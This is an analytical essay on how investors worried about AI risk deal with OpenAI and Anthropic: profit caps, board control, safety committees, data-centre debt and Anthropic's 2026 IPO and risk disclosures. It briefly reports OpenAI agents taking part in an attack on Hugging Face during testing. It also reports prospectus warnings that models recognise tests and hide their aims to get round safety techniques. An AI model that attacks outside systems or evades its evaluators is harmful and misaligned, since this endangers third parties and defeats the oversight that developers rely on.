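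Suppose someone invests $100,000 in a funding round, and others would have supplied 95% of that money otherwise. The investor has added $5,000 to AI development. If the shares later triple, the investor can donate the $200,000 profit to safety work. The donation makes up for the investment unless a dollar of development does more than 40 times as much harm as a dollar of safety work prevents. If others would have supplied only half the money, that threshold falls to four times.

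Nobody knows the real ratio, and donations could even do harm. In *Should I divest from AI*, one participant argued that paying for technical alignment research has made matters slightly worse, because developers can use the findings to build more capable systems. The same person did not object to funding public warnings or lobbying. Timing is also a problem, because profits may be largest just before a dangerous system appears, when little time is left to spend them. An investor in an unlisted company may be unable to sell by then.

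Only someone who judges the investment by its overall consequences can rely on this calculation. A bystander who promised to give the extra $5 to a road-safety charity would still have paid for the jump without the passengers' permission. Donations that lowered the total risk would improve everyone's prospects, but the people put at risk by the investment would still not have agreed to it.

Owning the shares can also change what the donor believes. A commenter on Benjamin Todd's post *AI stocks could crash* compared safety donors who own AI shares to climate donors who own oil shares. The commenter imagined a donor who always intends to sell, but not while prices are rising, and who would support a pause in AI development only after one more tenfold gain. The comment was satire and gave no evidence that real donors behave this way. But donors who own AI shares do have such an incentive, because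 the policies that might reduce the danger most, such as a pause, could also reduce the value of the shares.

Another participant suggested holding the shares in a private foundation or a donor-advised fund, an account whose money can go only to charity. The donor could no longer get rich from the shares, but would still want the fund to grow and might oppose policies that would shrink it. Setting the sale dates in advance would reduce the temptation to wait for a higher price.

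## OpenAI: a safety grant and a cap on investors' returns

Besides staying away or donating their profits, people who fear AI but have money to invest can buy influence over a company's conduct or agree to limits on their returns. OpenAI has tried both arrangements, starting when it was a small nonprofit laboratory.

### A board seat for $30 million

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy (2017), a charitable funder now called Coefficient Giving, recommended giving OpenAI $10 million a year for three years. Holden Karnofsky, who ran the funder, would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work jointly with another director. OpenAI had initially approached the funder about money for safety research, but the grant was for general support, so OpenAI could spend it on anything. Most of OpenAI's work at the time went into making AI more capable.

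Open Philanthropy expected the partnership to do more good than the money. Few organisations outside universities and governments were trying to build transformative AI and had the researchers to do it, and OpenAI and DeepMind seemed the most important. If such AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than groups that only studied the dangers. Through the partnership, Karnofsky could encourage safety research, help make it respectable and learn enough to respond to unforeseeable events. Open Philanthropy was willing to invest a lot for a small chance of a very large effect.

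Grants like this can look very cheap for the number of lives they might save. Suppose, as an invented example, that OpenAI would create a 5% risk of extinction, and that the board seat had a 1 in 1,000 chance of lowering it to 4%. The grant would then save 83,000 lives on average, for about $360 each. But if the grant also sped up AI development enough to raise the risk by 1 in 100,000, that would cancel the benefit. Nobody could measure either effect, so the funder had to rely on its judgement of OpenAI and the people who ran it.

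That judgement came partly from people with close ties to OpenAI. Two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The funder disclosed all this on its grant page, which OpenAI staff reviewed before publication. It also explained there that it had singled out OpenAI and DeepMind largely because of its technical advisers' views. Readers could therefore discount the funder's praise of OpenAI, but they had no independent assessment to use instead.

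Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, wrote that the grant was larger than all the funder's other AI safety grants combined. He argued that if the sum meant little to OpenAI, its real gain was the approval of a funder known for worrying about AI. Such approval can attract staff and donors, so the grant may have sped up OpenAI more than $30 million alone would have.

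In February 2018, after Elon Musk left the board, OpenAI listed Karnofsky as one of four directors. By March 2019 he was one of eight. He was on the board when OpenAI introduced the profit cap, but outsiders can't tell which decisions he changed because the board met in private. He left in 2021, the year the Amodeis and several colleagues founded Anthropic, so he had no vote when the board dismissed OpenAI's chief executive two years later. The funder was right about how important OpenAI would become, but its grant gave it only a few years' influence over a technology that it thought might take 20 years to arrive.

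### A limit of 100 times the investment

By 2019, OpenAI expected to need billions of dollars for computing power and staff. OpenAI (2019) announced OpenAI LP, a new company controlled by the nonprofit, in which investors and employees could earn a limited return. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and the nonprofit would own everything above that. In TechCrunch's example, a $10 million investment would have to return $1 billion before the limit applied. OpenAI expected to set lower limits in later rounds.

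Investors also had to sign an agreement that OpenAI's duty to its founding charter came first, even if they lost some or all of their stake. Only a minority of directors could hold stakes, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. OpenAI's website later warned investors that they could lose everything and should think of their investment as a donation, according to heise online's *Investments are donations*. One reason was that nobody knew what role money would play once AI could do most human work.

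A cap can change which risks an investor wants a company to take. The table shows the average payout for each dollar invested under four plans:

| Plan | Investor without a cap | Investor with a 100-fold cap | Nonprofit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain 100-fold return | $100 | $100 | $0 |
| Even chance of a 1,000-fold return or nothing | $500 | $50 | $450 |
| Certain 10-fold return | $10 | $10 | $0 |
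| Even chance of a 90-fold return or nothing | $45 | $45 | $0 |

An investor without a cap prefers an even chance of a 1,000-fold return to a certain 100-fold return, because the gamble pays five times as much on average. With the cap, the gamble pays half as much on average as the certain return, so the investor prefers the certain return. The cap works without anyone estimating the probability of a catastrophe, which is an advantage over most other ways of making investors cautious.

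The cap has no effect when neither plan would reach it, as in the last two rows. It also leaves an investor's possible loss unchanged, so the investor still loses no more money from extinction than from bankruptcy. A 100-fold cap also would not have stopped the race in Tan's model, where companies start racing when the prize is less than twice the investment.

The cap also shifts the reward for gambling to the nonprofit, which gets nothing from the certain 100-fold return and an average of $450 from the gamble. The cap therefore makes the company safer only if the nonprofit's directors care about more than money and can overrule everyone else.

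OpenAI set different caps for different investors. Fortune (2019) reported that Microsoft, which invested $1 billion that year, was not in the first round and that OpenAI would not disclose Microsoft's cap, though The Fletcher School gives it as 100-fold. According to a forum post, *Info on OpenAI's “profit cap”*, OpenAI negotiated a cap with each later investor, and Altman said in 2021 that it was in "single digits". A lower cap starts to affect an investor's choices at lower returns. For example, an investor with a 9-fold cap would prefer a certain 5-fold return to an even chance of a 20-fold return, while an investor without a cap would prefer the even chance.

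The same post cites press reports that the caps would rise by 20% a year from 2025, a change OpenAI had not acknowledged. At that rate, a 100-fold cap would reach 207-fold after four years, and the investor in the table would again prefer the gamble.

### The board crisis of November 2023

On 17 November 2023, the nonprofit's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had no seat on the board but offered to hire them. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

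The consumer group Public Citizen cited the episode when it asked California's attorney general to investigate whether the for-profit company now controlled the nonprofit. The board clearly had the legal power to dismiss Altman, since it did so in a day. But neither that power nor a profit cap could make the staff stay, and a laboratory without its researchers would have been worth little to the mission or to investors.

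The crisis is weaker evidence of what would happen in a dispute over safety, because the directors did not accuse Altman of trying to release a dangerous model and gave employees little explanation. Staff might be more willing to support a board that published evidence of a specific danger.

### How the cap ended

In late 2024, OpenAI raised $6.6 billion that would become debt unless the company adopted a more conventional structure without profit caps, according to The Fletcher School. Transformer's *Is OpenAI being fair to its non-profit?* reported that OpenAI had two years to do this and planned to compensate the nonprofit with shares worth about $37.5 billion.

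OpenAI's first plan would have ended the nonprofit's control. After talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI (2025) announced in May that the nonprofit would keep control and the for-profit would become a public benefit corporation. US companies of this type must by law balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. Altman argued that the cap on investors' returns had made sense when one laboratory seemed likely to dominate AI, but no longer did now that there were many strong competitors.

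Not For Private Gain, a coalition of critics, objected that directors of the new company would no longer have a duty to put the mission ahead of investors. The attorneys general preserved that duty only for safety decisions.

| | From 2019 | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Investors' returns | A limit for each investor | No limit |
| Nonprofit's share | Everything above the limits | 26%, plus more if the shares rise enough |
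| Directors' duty in ordinary business | Mission first | Balance the mission with other interests |
| Directors' duty on safety and security | Mission first | Consider only the mission |

The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received shares worth about $130 billion, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Microsoft held roughly 27% of the company, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The Foundation's shares were worth more than three times the $37.5 billion reported in 2024, mostly because OpenAI's valuation had risen from about $157 billion to $500 billion. The nonprofit's stake was about a quarter of the company both times.

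Whether the nonprofit got a good deal depends on how valuable OpenAI becomes. Suppose, for illustration, that investors and employees could have received at most $1 trillion in total under their caps. If OpenAI ended up worth $500 billion, the nonprofit would have received nothing under the old arrangement and would get $130 billion under the new one. If OpenAI ended up worth $10 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $9 trillion under the old arrangement and would get $2.6 trillion under the new one. Under this assumption, the new arrangement is better for the nonprofit if OpenAI is worth less than about $1.35 trillion, and worse if it is worth more.

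The Foundation also has a warrant, a right to more shares if OpenAI's share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years. These shares would recover some of the difference, but OpenAI describes the amount only as "significant". Although the conversion made the nonprofit richer in ordinary circumstances, the nonprofit would probably have less than under the old structure in the extraordinary circumstances that the cap was designed for.

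### Who can stop a release on safety grounds

Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board can halt a model's release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The Foundation also appoints the company's directors and can remove them, using special voting shares called Class N stock. It must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before agreeing to weaken those voting rights. Investors can't order or overrule a halt. The attorney general can't order one under the memorandum either, but can enforce the memorandum in court.

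The committee has used its power. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had formally requested a delay twice and had delayed other models by asking for more information. He said nobody had resisted, according to Not For Private Gain (2026). This is good evidence that the committee can delay models in practice, but OpenAI has not said which models were involved or how long the delays lasted.

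Independence is a bigger problem. The states required OpenAI to have, within a year, a second director who serves only on the Foundation's board, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). OpenAI met this condition in September 2026 by appointing Christiano, one of the two researchers named in the 2017 grant's disclosures. Christiano's *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) gives much the same reason for joining as the funder gave for its grant, that he could reduce the risk from inside, although his seat didn't require a payment.

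*OpenAI Report Card* (2026) points out that nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. Altman and another director, Adam D'Angelo, also own shares in Cerebras, a chipmaker that signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the agreement with California. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the company. Kolter's testimony partly counters this criticism.

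The Foundation also has a financial reason to avoid a halt. Its stake is now worth $167 billion, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), so a decision that cut OpenAI's value by a tenth would cost it almost $17 billion. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, presents this link as an advantage because a more successful company gives the charity more to spend. The extra money does help the Foundation fund medical research, but the link also makes it harder to stop a profitable model.

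The Foundation could reduce this conflict by selling its ordinary shares. It would still control the board through its Class N stock, as Aguilar and Bracy (2026) point out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI’s corporate switch from nonprofit status*.

The 2026 attack on Hugging Face exposed another weakness because it happened during testing, before any release. On 27 June, OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that there was no need to stop it. When agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests three days later. About 700 agents later took part in the attack, and OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible.

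Not For Private Gain found no public information on whether the safety committee knew about the earlier problems, and no sign that its part-time members have their own staff. The agreement with California covers model development as well as release, but does not define "safety and security" decisions. A committee that learns of a danger only when a model is ready for release may be too late to prevent it.

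### Stargate and the rent

OpenAI now depends on its partners' borrowing as well as its shareholders' money. In January 2025, OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank announced Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion over four years on data centres in the United States. Partners build or own many of the sites and borrow to pay for them, and OpenAI uses the computing power or leases the buildings.

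Lenders have been wary. Banks spent more than six months trying to sell $38 billion of construction debt for sites in Texas and Wisconsin, according to Kimani's *Brookfield, NextEra To Build $100 Billion AI Hub* (2026). Buyers didn't want to depend so heavily on a single tenant, and the banks had to accept a discount. In July 2026, S&P cut the credit rating of Oracle, which leases the sites, to one step above junk because of its spending on data centres. Oracle raised another $20 billion in November and said it had all the money it needed for its OpenAI contract, according to UA.News' *Oracle says OpenAI contract is fully funded*.

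For another site, in Ohio, the chipmaker Nvidia has agreed to cover some of the losses if a tenant fails. In August, Deutscher (2026) reported OpenAI's lease in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*. On the same day, Lilly (2026) reported in *NVIDIA Backs OpenAI’s Gigantic 8GW Ohio AI Mega-Campus In Restructured Deal* that Nvidia would support a first phase of 4.25 gigawatts and invest $1.5 billion in the developer.

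Nvidia's guarantees cover nine buildings and could cost it up to $105 billion, according to Perera's *Who Pays First* (2026). Each guarantee takes effect only when its building is ready, and Nvidia expects the first to take effect no earlier than 2028. After that, a main payment would come due only if the tenant defaulted and did not fix the default in time. The guarantees make the site easier to finance, but they give lenders less reason to check whether OpenAI can pay its rent, and they do not help outsiders whom an AI system might harm.

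A lender gets only interest, so, like an investor with a very low cap on returns, it has no reason to want a gamble on a 1,000-fold return. But it does want the rent to arrive on time, and stopping a release could reduce the income that pays the rent. A landlord can demand rent whatever the safety committee decides, whereas OpenAI's early investors had agreed that the mission came before their money.

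The committee may legally ignore shareholders' profits, but the company must still pay its debts. OpenAI's revenue was about $2 billion a month in March 2026, so withdrawing a model that brought in half of it would cost about $1 billion a month. If OpenAI then ran short of money, it would have to ask investors for more, and they could set conditions, as they did in 2024.

### A listing postponed to 2027

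OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026 (Eadicicco and Duffy, 2026, *OpenAI files for IPO*). That September, Altman ruled out a 2026 listing because of "everything happening with safety" (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). He also called a 10% chance of killing everybody by the end of the decade "unacceptable" (Bloomberg, 2026, *‘Ill-advised moment’*). Three days before Altman's interview appeared, Christiano estimated the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three. He thinks most people could die in such an event, so his estimate is close to the risk Altman rejects.

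OpenAI also had commercial reasons to wait. It was already considering a delay in June, while shares in Musk's newly listed SpaceX were falling, according to Reuters' *OpenAI IPO will not happen in 2026 amid AI safety fears* (2026). By December, OpenAI expected to list in the first half of 2027 and was trying to raise up to $20 billion privately at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. It had hoped to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but investors showed too little interest, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). The postponement is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI will put safety ahead of money.

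Aguilar and Bracy, who belong to a coalition critical of OpenAI, want the US financial regulator to delay the listing until OpenAI fully explains these governance risks. They warn that buyers would own shares in a company whose controlling charity must put its mission ahead of the share price. An investor worried about extinction should welcome that, provided the arrangement survives the listing. California's agreement offers some protection because, with some exceptions, the company needs the Foundation's approval to issue new shares that carry a vote on directors.

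### Was the cap untenable, or did investors win?

OpenAI arguably could not afford to keep the cap because it needs so much money. It raised $122 billion in March 2026, about 4,000 times the 2017 grant. It has raised more than $185 billion since its founding and may spend over $100 billion more than it earns by 2029, according to Christopher, in *What ChatGPT maker OpenAI’s IPO plans mean for the future*. Donors could hardly supply that much, and investors who disliked a cap could buy shares in Google or, in later funding rounds, Anthropic, which relies on a trust with a say over its board instead of a profit cap. A different limit for each investor would also have made the shares awkward to trade on a stock exchange.

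But a high cap would have cost new investors very little. Someone who invested at the March valuation of $852 billion would earn a 100-fold return only if OpenAI became worth $85 trillion, and a 10-fold return only at $8.5 trillion, even if it never issued another share. OpenAI could have offered new investors high caps and kept the old ones for its early backers, who had the most to gain from abolishing them. If the first investors bought in at a valuation of $3 billion (an assumed figure), they would have reached their 100-fold limit at $300 billion, again ignoring new shares. OpenAI was worth $500 billion when it abolished the cap.

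The best evidence that investors' claims prevailed is that investors made removing the caps a condition of their funding in the 2024 round. They did not get everything they might have wanted, since the Foundation still appoints the directors and can stop a release. It kept those powers after two state governments intervened, which suggests that the nonprofit's bargaining position was weak.

Both explanations are partly right. OpenAI's need for capital gave investors leverage, which explains why the company had to offer better terms, but not why it had to remove every limit on returns, including those on money it had already received. Competition made a voluntary cap hard to keep, because investors could get uncapped returns elsewhere. A law that capped returns at every frontier AI company would remove that alternative within one country, but early investors would still have a strong reason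 to lobby against the cap once their returns came close to it.

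## Anthropic: from safety-minded backers to a stock market listing

Anthropic also began with money from people who feared AI, but it never limited its investors' returns. Its seven founders, all former OpenAI employees, designed shares that keep outside investors from controlling the company. In November 2026, it held the largest initial public offering on record (IPO, a company's first sale of shares on a stock exchange).

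### The first backers

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped create Skype, led Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021. *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever* lists him among the company's first investors. Tallinn had already helped found two organisations concerned with existential risk, and he had invested in DeepMind partly so that someone worried about the danger would have a voice there. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, also invested in the Anthropic round. He was the main donor to Open Philanthropy, which had given OpenAI $30 million in the hope of similar influence.

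Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, supplied most of the next round, which raised $580 million in 2022. Bankman-Fried was then a large donor to work on existential risk. FTX went bankrupt that November, and a jury later convicted him of stealing from its customers. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* reports that FTX owned roughly 8% of Anthropic and that FTX's administrators sold shares for $884 million in 2024. The shares went to buyers who didn't necessarily have Bankman-Fried's concern about extinction, the largest of which was a state fund from Abu Dhabi.

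Critics say these backers sped up the race by funding another competitor. The two rounds make up only 0.5% of the $141 billion that Anthropic had raised by June 2026, but they probably mattered more than their size suggests, because a company with no product has few other sources of money.

Anthropic's use of the money gives each side some support. In the summer of 2022, it finished training the first version of Claude, but Amodei held it back because he didn't want to set off a race, according to TIME's *Inside Anthropic*. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later, and the race began anyway. Holding Claude back probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars, which suggests that its founders meant what they had told their backers. But by March 2024, Anthropic was selling what was by some measures the most capable model available to the public.

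Tallinn has since put more weight on public rules. In 2023, he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and after OpenAI's board crisis he said the world should not rely on voluntary governance schemes working as intended. His remarks imply that choosing a careful company is not enough, though an investor can consistently hold shares in a company and want a law to restrain it.

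The early backers can also give away their gains. Anthropic was worth around $20 billion in 2024 and about $1.27 trillion after its first day of trading, so those who kept their shares could pay for far more safety work than they could have in 2021.

### Money tied to computing capacity

From 2023, Anthropic also took money from companies that sell it computing power. Amazon has invested $13 billion, may invest another $20 billion, and has agreed to provide up to $15 billion in financing, according to Mint's *Explained*. Amazon releases the financing in $5 billion instalments as Anthropic reaches agreed levels of computing capacity, not as its models pass safety tests.

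Amazon can own at most 12% of Anthropic, and it has no voting shares or board seat. Its influence comes from its contracts and from being one of the company's main sales channels. In the first half of 2026, 48% of Anthropic's revenue came through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also develop competing models.

### What the prospectus warns

Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026. Its best-known sentence reports concerns, raised inside the company and by others, that sufficiently advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if developers fail to use appropriate safeguards, oversight and security. According to the same sentence, the danger would be greatest if people misused, copied or weaponised the systems, or let them act with a high degree of autonomy. Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026)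 reproduces the sentence in full.

The sentence gives no probability and doesn't present the concern as Anthropic's own conclusion. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amodei has publicly put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz complains that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and plays down the danger to sound like a normal business.

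The conditions are less reassuring than they look, because Anthropic's business plan involves giving its models more autonomy. The models already write a large and growing share of the company's code and do more and more of its research, including safety research. Mowshowitz takes the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to build better AI.

The risk section fills 93 of the filing's 335 pages. It runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). But length is a poor measure of danger. The quantum computing company Quantinuum wrote 50,400 words about its risks, and few people consider its machines an existential risk.

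Anthropic's admissions about safety testing are more useful to an investor. They describe several ways in which a dangerous model could pass:

- Models can recognise that someone is testing them, which the September draft called a "significant limitation" on assessing their safety, according to Hindustan Times.
- Models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their aims, so Anthropic's ability to measure alignment "may decline".
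- New abilities can appear during training and go unnoticed until after release.
- A model that helps build its successor could pass on flaws that are hard to find, and new models could arrive faster than Anthropic can evaluate them, as CBS News reported.

These limits mean that investors should find good test results less reassuring as models improve. The limits also weaken Anthropic's promise to slow down when safety requires it, since the company may not be able to tell when it does.

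### Revenue and losses

In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $33.2 billion and a net loss of $104 billion, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). About $94.3 billion of the loss was a non-cash accounting charge. Anthropic had raised money partly by issuing notes that investors could exchange for shares, and when the company became more valuable, accounting rules counted the shares' higher value as a loss.

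About 4% more revenue would have covered the running costs of Anthropic's ordinary business. The largest of those costs was computing, at $18.8 billion. In the first half of the year, at least 66% of computing spending went to training, research and internal use rather than serving customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

### What the totals for computing commitments count

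Press reports have given very different figures for how much Anthropic has promised to spend on computing. One figure, $518 billion, comes from a confidential draft that Reuters saw in September. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* lists the amounts for six partners: $161.2 billion for equipment leases connected with Broadcom, $111.1 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon, $31.4 billion for Microsoft, up to $84.5 billion for Elon Musk's xAI, and about $20 billion for the chipmaker AMD.

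The first four come to $414 billion, or 80% of the total. That matches the share that Anthropic said it could not cancel or would have to pay regardless of use. Anthropic called the $518 billion total a minimum, but it includes the most that Anthropic might pay under the xAI agreement, most of which it could cancel with 90 days' notice.

Anthropic left the total blank in the October prospectus, so journalists added up the contracts themselves. The company filled in the figure on 10 November.

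| Total | Origin | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $518 billion | September draft | Six partners over about a decade |
| $637 billion | Press sum from the October prospectus | Seven named suppliers |
| Up to $807 billion | Press tally in October | Firm agreements and conditional ones |
| $900.9 billion | Amended prospectus, 10 November | All purchase commitments and leases, some lasting until 2045 |

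The rise from $518 billion to $900.9 billion in six weeks overstates how much Anthropic's plans grew, because the later total covers more kinds of contract and a longer period. Some of the increase does reflect larger commitments. For example, the xAI agreement grew to as much as $120.5 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments* gives a slightly lower total from the amended prospectus, probably because it leaves out commitments unrelated to computing.

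The timing of the payments matters more to a decision to slow down than their total. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion of the $900.9 billion in the year to September 2027. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $16.9 billion, or $68 billion a year at that rate. It has therefore promised its suppliers slightly more than its customers currently pay it, even before it pays any staff, so the plan works only if revenue keeps growing.

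### Who controls Anthropic

The public bought Class A shares, which carry one vote each. Founder LLC, a company owned by the founders, holds a single Class F share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, however many new Class A shares Anthropic issues. A majority of the seven founders decides how to vote that share, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings*. Any four founders can therefore outvote all the other shareholders on those matters.

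The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the board. Its trustees are outsiders who do not share in the company's profits as ordinary shareholders do, and their special shares have no financial value. Mowshowitz reports that the founders can overrule the trust if Anthropic's employees support them. Employees vote on this through another class of shares, which Anthropic gives them almost entirely in proportion to the stock each has pledged to charity.

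The trust chooses directors but doesn't decide whether to train or release a model, whereas OpenAI's safety committee can halt a release. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, on the itbb newsletter, argues that nobody, including the trust, customers, suppliers and public shareholders, can now stop Anthropic's next training run against management's wishes. Directors chosen by the trust could presumably dismiss Amodei, but the dismissal might not last. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, and he was chief executive again within days.

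Anthropic, like OpenAI, is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance profit with its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". This duty protects directors who give up profit for safety, because shareholders can't win a lawsuit merely by showing that another decision would have made more money. It does much less to force directors to choose safety. Delaware law lets only shareholders sue over the balance, so people endangered by an Anthropic model can't sue under this law unless they own shares. In a listed company, the shareholders who sue must own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

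The company is giving 5% of its shares to an Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing*. The shares carry no votes while the fund holds them. At the close of the first day of trading, 5% of the outstanding shares was worth about $64 billion. The founders have also pledged to give away 80% of their own shares, but each founder is worth more than $20 billion and would keep at least $4 billion. The gifts make the founders' personal wealth less of a reason to hurry. But like the OpenAI Foundation, the fund and the charities will have more to spend if the share price rises.

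With this structure, shareholders cannot force Anthropic to speed up if they are impatient or slow down if they are worried. Berk and van Binsbergen advise ethical investors to buy shares and vote them, but at Anthropic they could not outvote the founders.

### Slowing down while the bills keep coming

At the opening of trading on 19 November, Amodei promised to pace the training and release of models, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that they were safe. He said Anthropic would not bend to business pressure. However, Anthropic's largest contracts make no allowance for such a delay. It must spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's services by April 2036, so if it uses only $80 billion of them, it must still pay the other $30 billion. Google's contract has a similar clause.

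How much this matters depends on what Anthropic stops doing:

| What Anthropic stops | Revenue lost at once | What it can do with the computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Training the next model | None | Serve customers or do safety research |
| Releasing a finished model | Sales the new model would have brought | Serve customers with older models |
| Selling an existing model | That model's sales | Run other models, if customers accept them |

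Anthropic runs its computing as a single pool and says customers want more than it can supply. A short delay in training could raise its income, because the chips could do paid work instead. The six-week delay it announced on 30 November covers about $8 billion of committed payments, but little of that money has to be wasted. Its shares rose 15.9% that day, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. One day's price change is weak evidence of how investors view delays, but it doesn't suggest they objected to this one.

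A long pause would be much more expensive for Anthropic if rivals didn't join it. About 79% of its revenue depends on how much customers use its models, and those customers could switch to better ones. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest computing deals would together cost about $103 billion a year on average once suppliers had delivered everything. If revenue halved from its third-quarter pace, to $34 billion a year, and other costs stayed at about $21 billion, Anthropic would have a shortfall of about $90 billion a year.

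Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and credit lines at the end of September, and raised up to $107 billion more in November. Together these would cover the shortfall for almost three years if banks didn't withdraw the credit. Contracts alone therefore wouldn't prevent Anthropic from pausing for a year. But a year's pause could use up most of the money it raised in November, and its managers would know that from the start.

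Some of Anthropic's financing would also become more expensive as its revenue fell. Anthropic may pay part of its Broadcom leases by issuing up to $42 billion of notes at 9% interest, according to UA.News. If it misses certain revenue conditions, the rate rises to 13%, which would add $1.7 billion a year in interest on the full amount. The holders could then also exchange the notes for shares at 85% of the market price, receiving about $49 billion of stock for $42 billion of debt. Lenders could avoid penalizing a safety pause by disregarding the revenue lost to it when they test whether the conditions are met.

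Competition probably explains Anthropic's decisions to date better than its computing costs do. The company will wait 14 days before using a new advanced model to help build the next one, although Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, according to Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*. The chips would cost the same during either wait and could do other work. But Anthropic would lose ground to its rivals during a longer wait, and Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the company will not slow down substantially unless the industry does too.

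### What a risk disclosure does

A company that sells shares to the US public must describe the important risks to their value. If it leaves out or misstates an important fact, buyers who lose money can sue. Courts have also allowed lawsuits against companies that described a problem as merely possible after it had already happened.

John Coffee, a securities-law expert at Columbia Law School, said that proper disclosure of the risks would limit Anthropic's liability for securities fraud if disaster struck, according to Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?*. He called product liability a different matter. A warning to shareholders doesn't stop someone from suing over harm a model has caused them.

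The regulator checks whether a company has disclosed what the law requires, not whether its product is safe enough to build. The State of AI points out that talking about existential risk had long had few downsides for Anthropic and helped its image, whereas a prospectus carries legal liability. That makes the warning slightly better evidence of the company's beliefs than a speech would be. The difference is small because a company can get into trouble for omitting a risk but seldom does for including an unnecessary one.

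The disclosure can protect Anthropic only after a disaster that people survive, such as a cyberattack by one of its models that halved the company's market value. People hurt by such an attack would gain nothing from the warning unless they also owned shares.

### Why the sale says little about extinction

Anthropic's IPO on 19 November sold 980 million shares at $83 each, for $81.3 billion. Investors had ordered about six times as many shares as were available. Business partners bought another $26 billion of stock privately. The shares opened on the Nasdaq at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, 17% above the offer price, according to The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026).

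Brad Gerstner, whose firm Altimeter Capital co-led an earlier funding round, had said in September that "the market knows how to price risk". The market can price the risk that Anthropic loses money, but the risk of extinction gives a buyer no reason to prefer one investment over another. Mowshowitz makes this point about Anthropic's shares and bonds, which would perform identically if its AI killed everyone.

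A risk confined to the company should lower its share price, but the effect would be hard to detect. If investors became convinced of a 10% chance that an accident would bankrupt Anthropic and leave the rest of the economy intact, the shares should lose about 10% of their value, or $8.30 at the offer price. That is less than the $14.33 they fell between the opening and the close on the first day of trading.

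The buyers also did not represent the people at risk. The IPO covered about 7.5% of the outstanding shares, and anyone who thought the danger unacceptable could decline to buy without lowering the price much. Those who bought at $83 had gained $13.9 billion by the evening, so an investor could have ordered shares only to resell them within hours. An investor might also have believed that the risk was far too high but that Anthropic would build the same models whoever owned the stock. The sale shows that enough people expected to make money, but they could have held almost any opinion about extinction.

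### Anthropic's case and its critics' case

Amodei rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. In the second of his essays on pacing, he argues that the risk depends on how developers train, test and restrain their models, and that these choices matter most when many developers can build powerful AI. His strategy of setting standards that competitors copy requires Anthropic to stay near the front of AI development, which takes computing power that costs very large sums.

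Anthropic says the money from the IPO could also give it more freedom in choosing equipment and sources of finance. Lenders and landlords can demand what they are owed during a pause, but shareholders can't demand repayment. If Anthropic was going to raise $107 billion anyway, selling shares therefore left it better able to slow down than borrowing would have.

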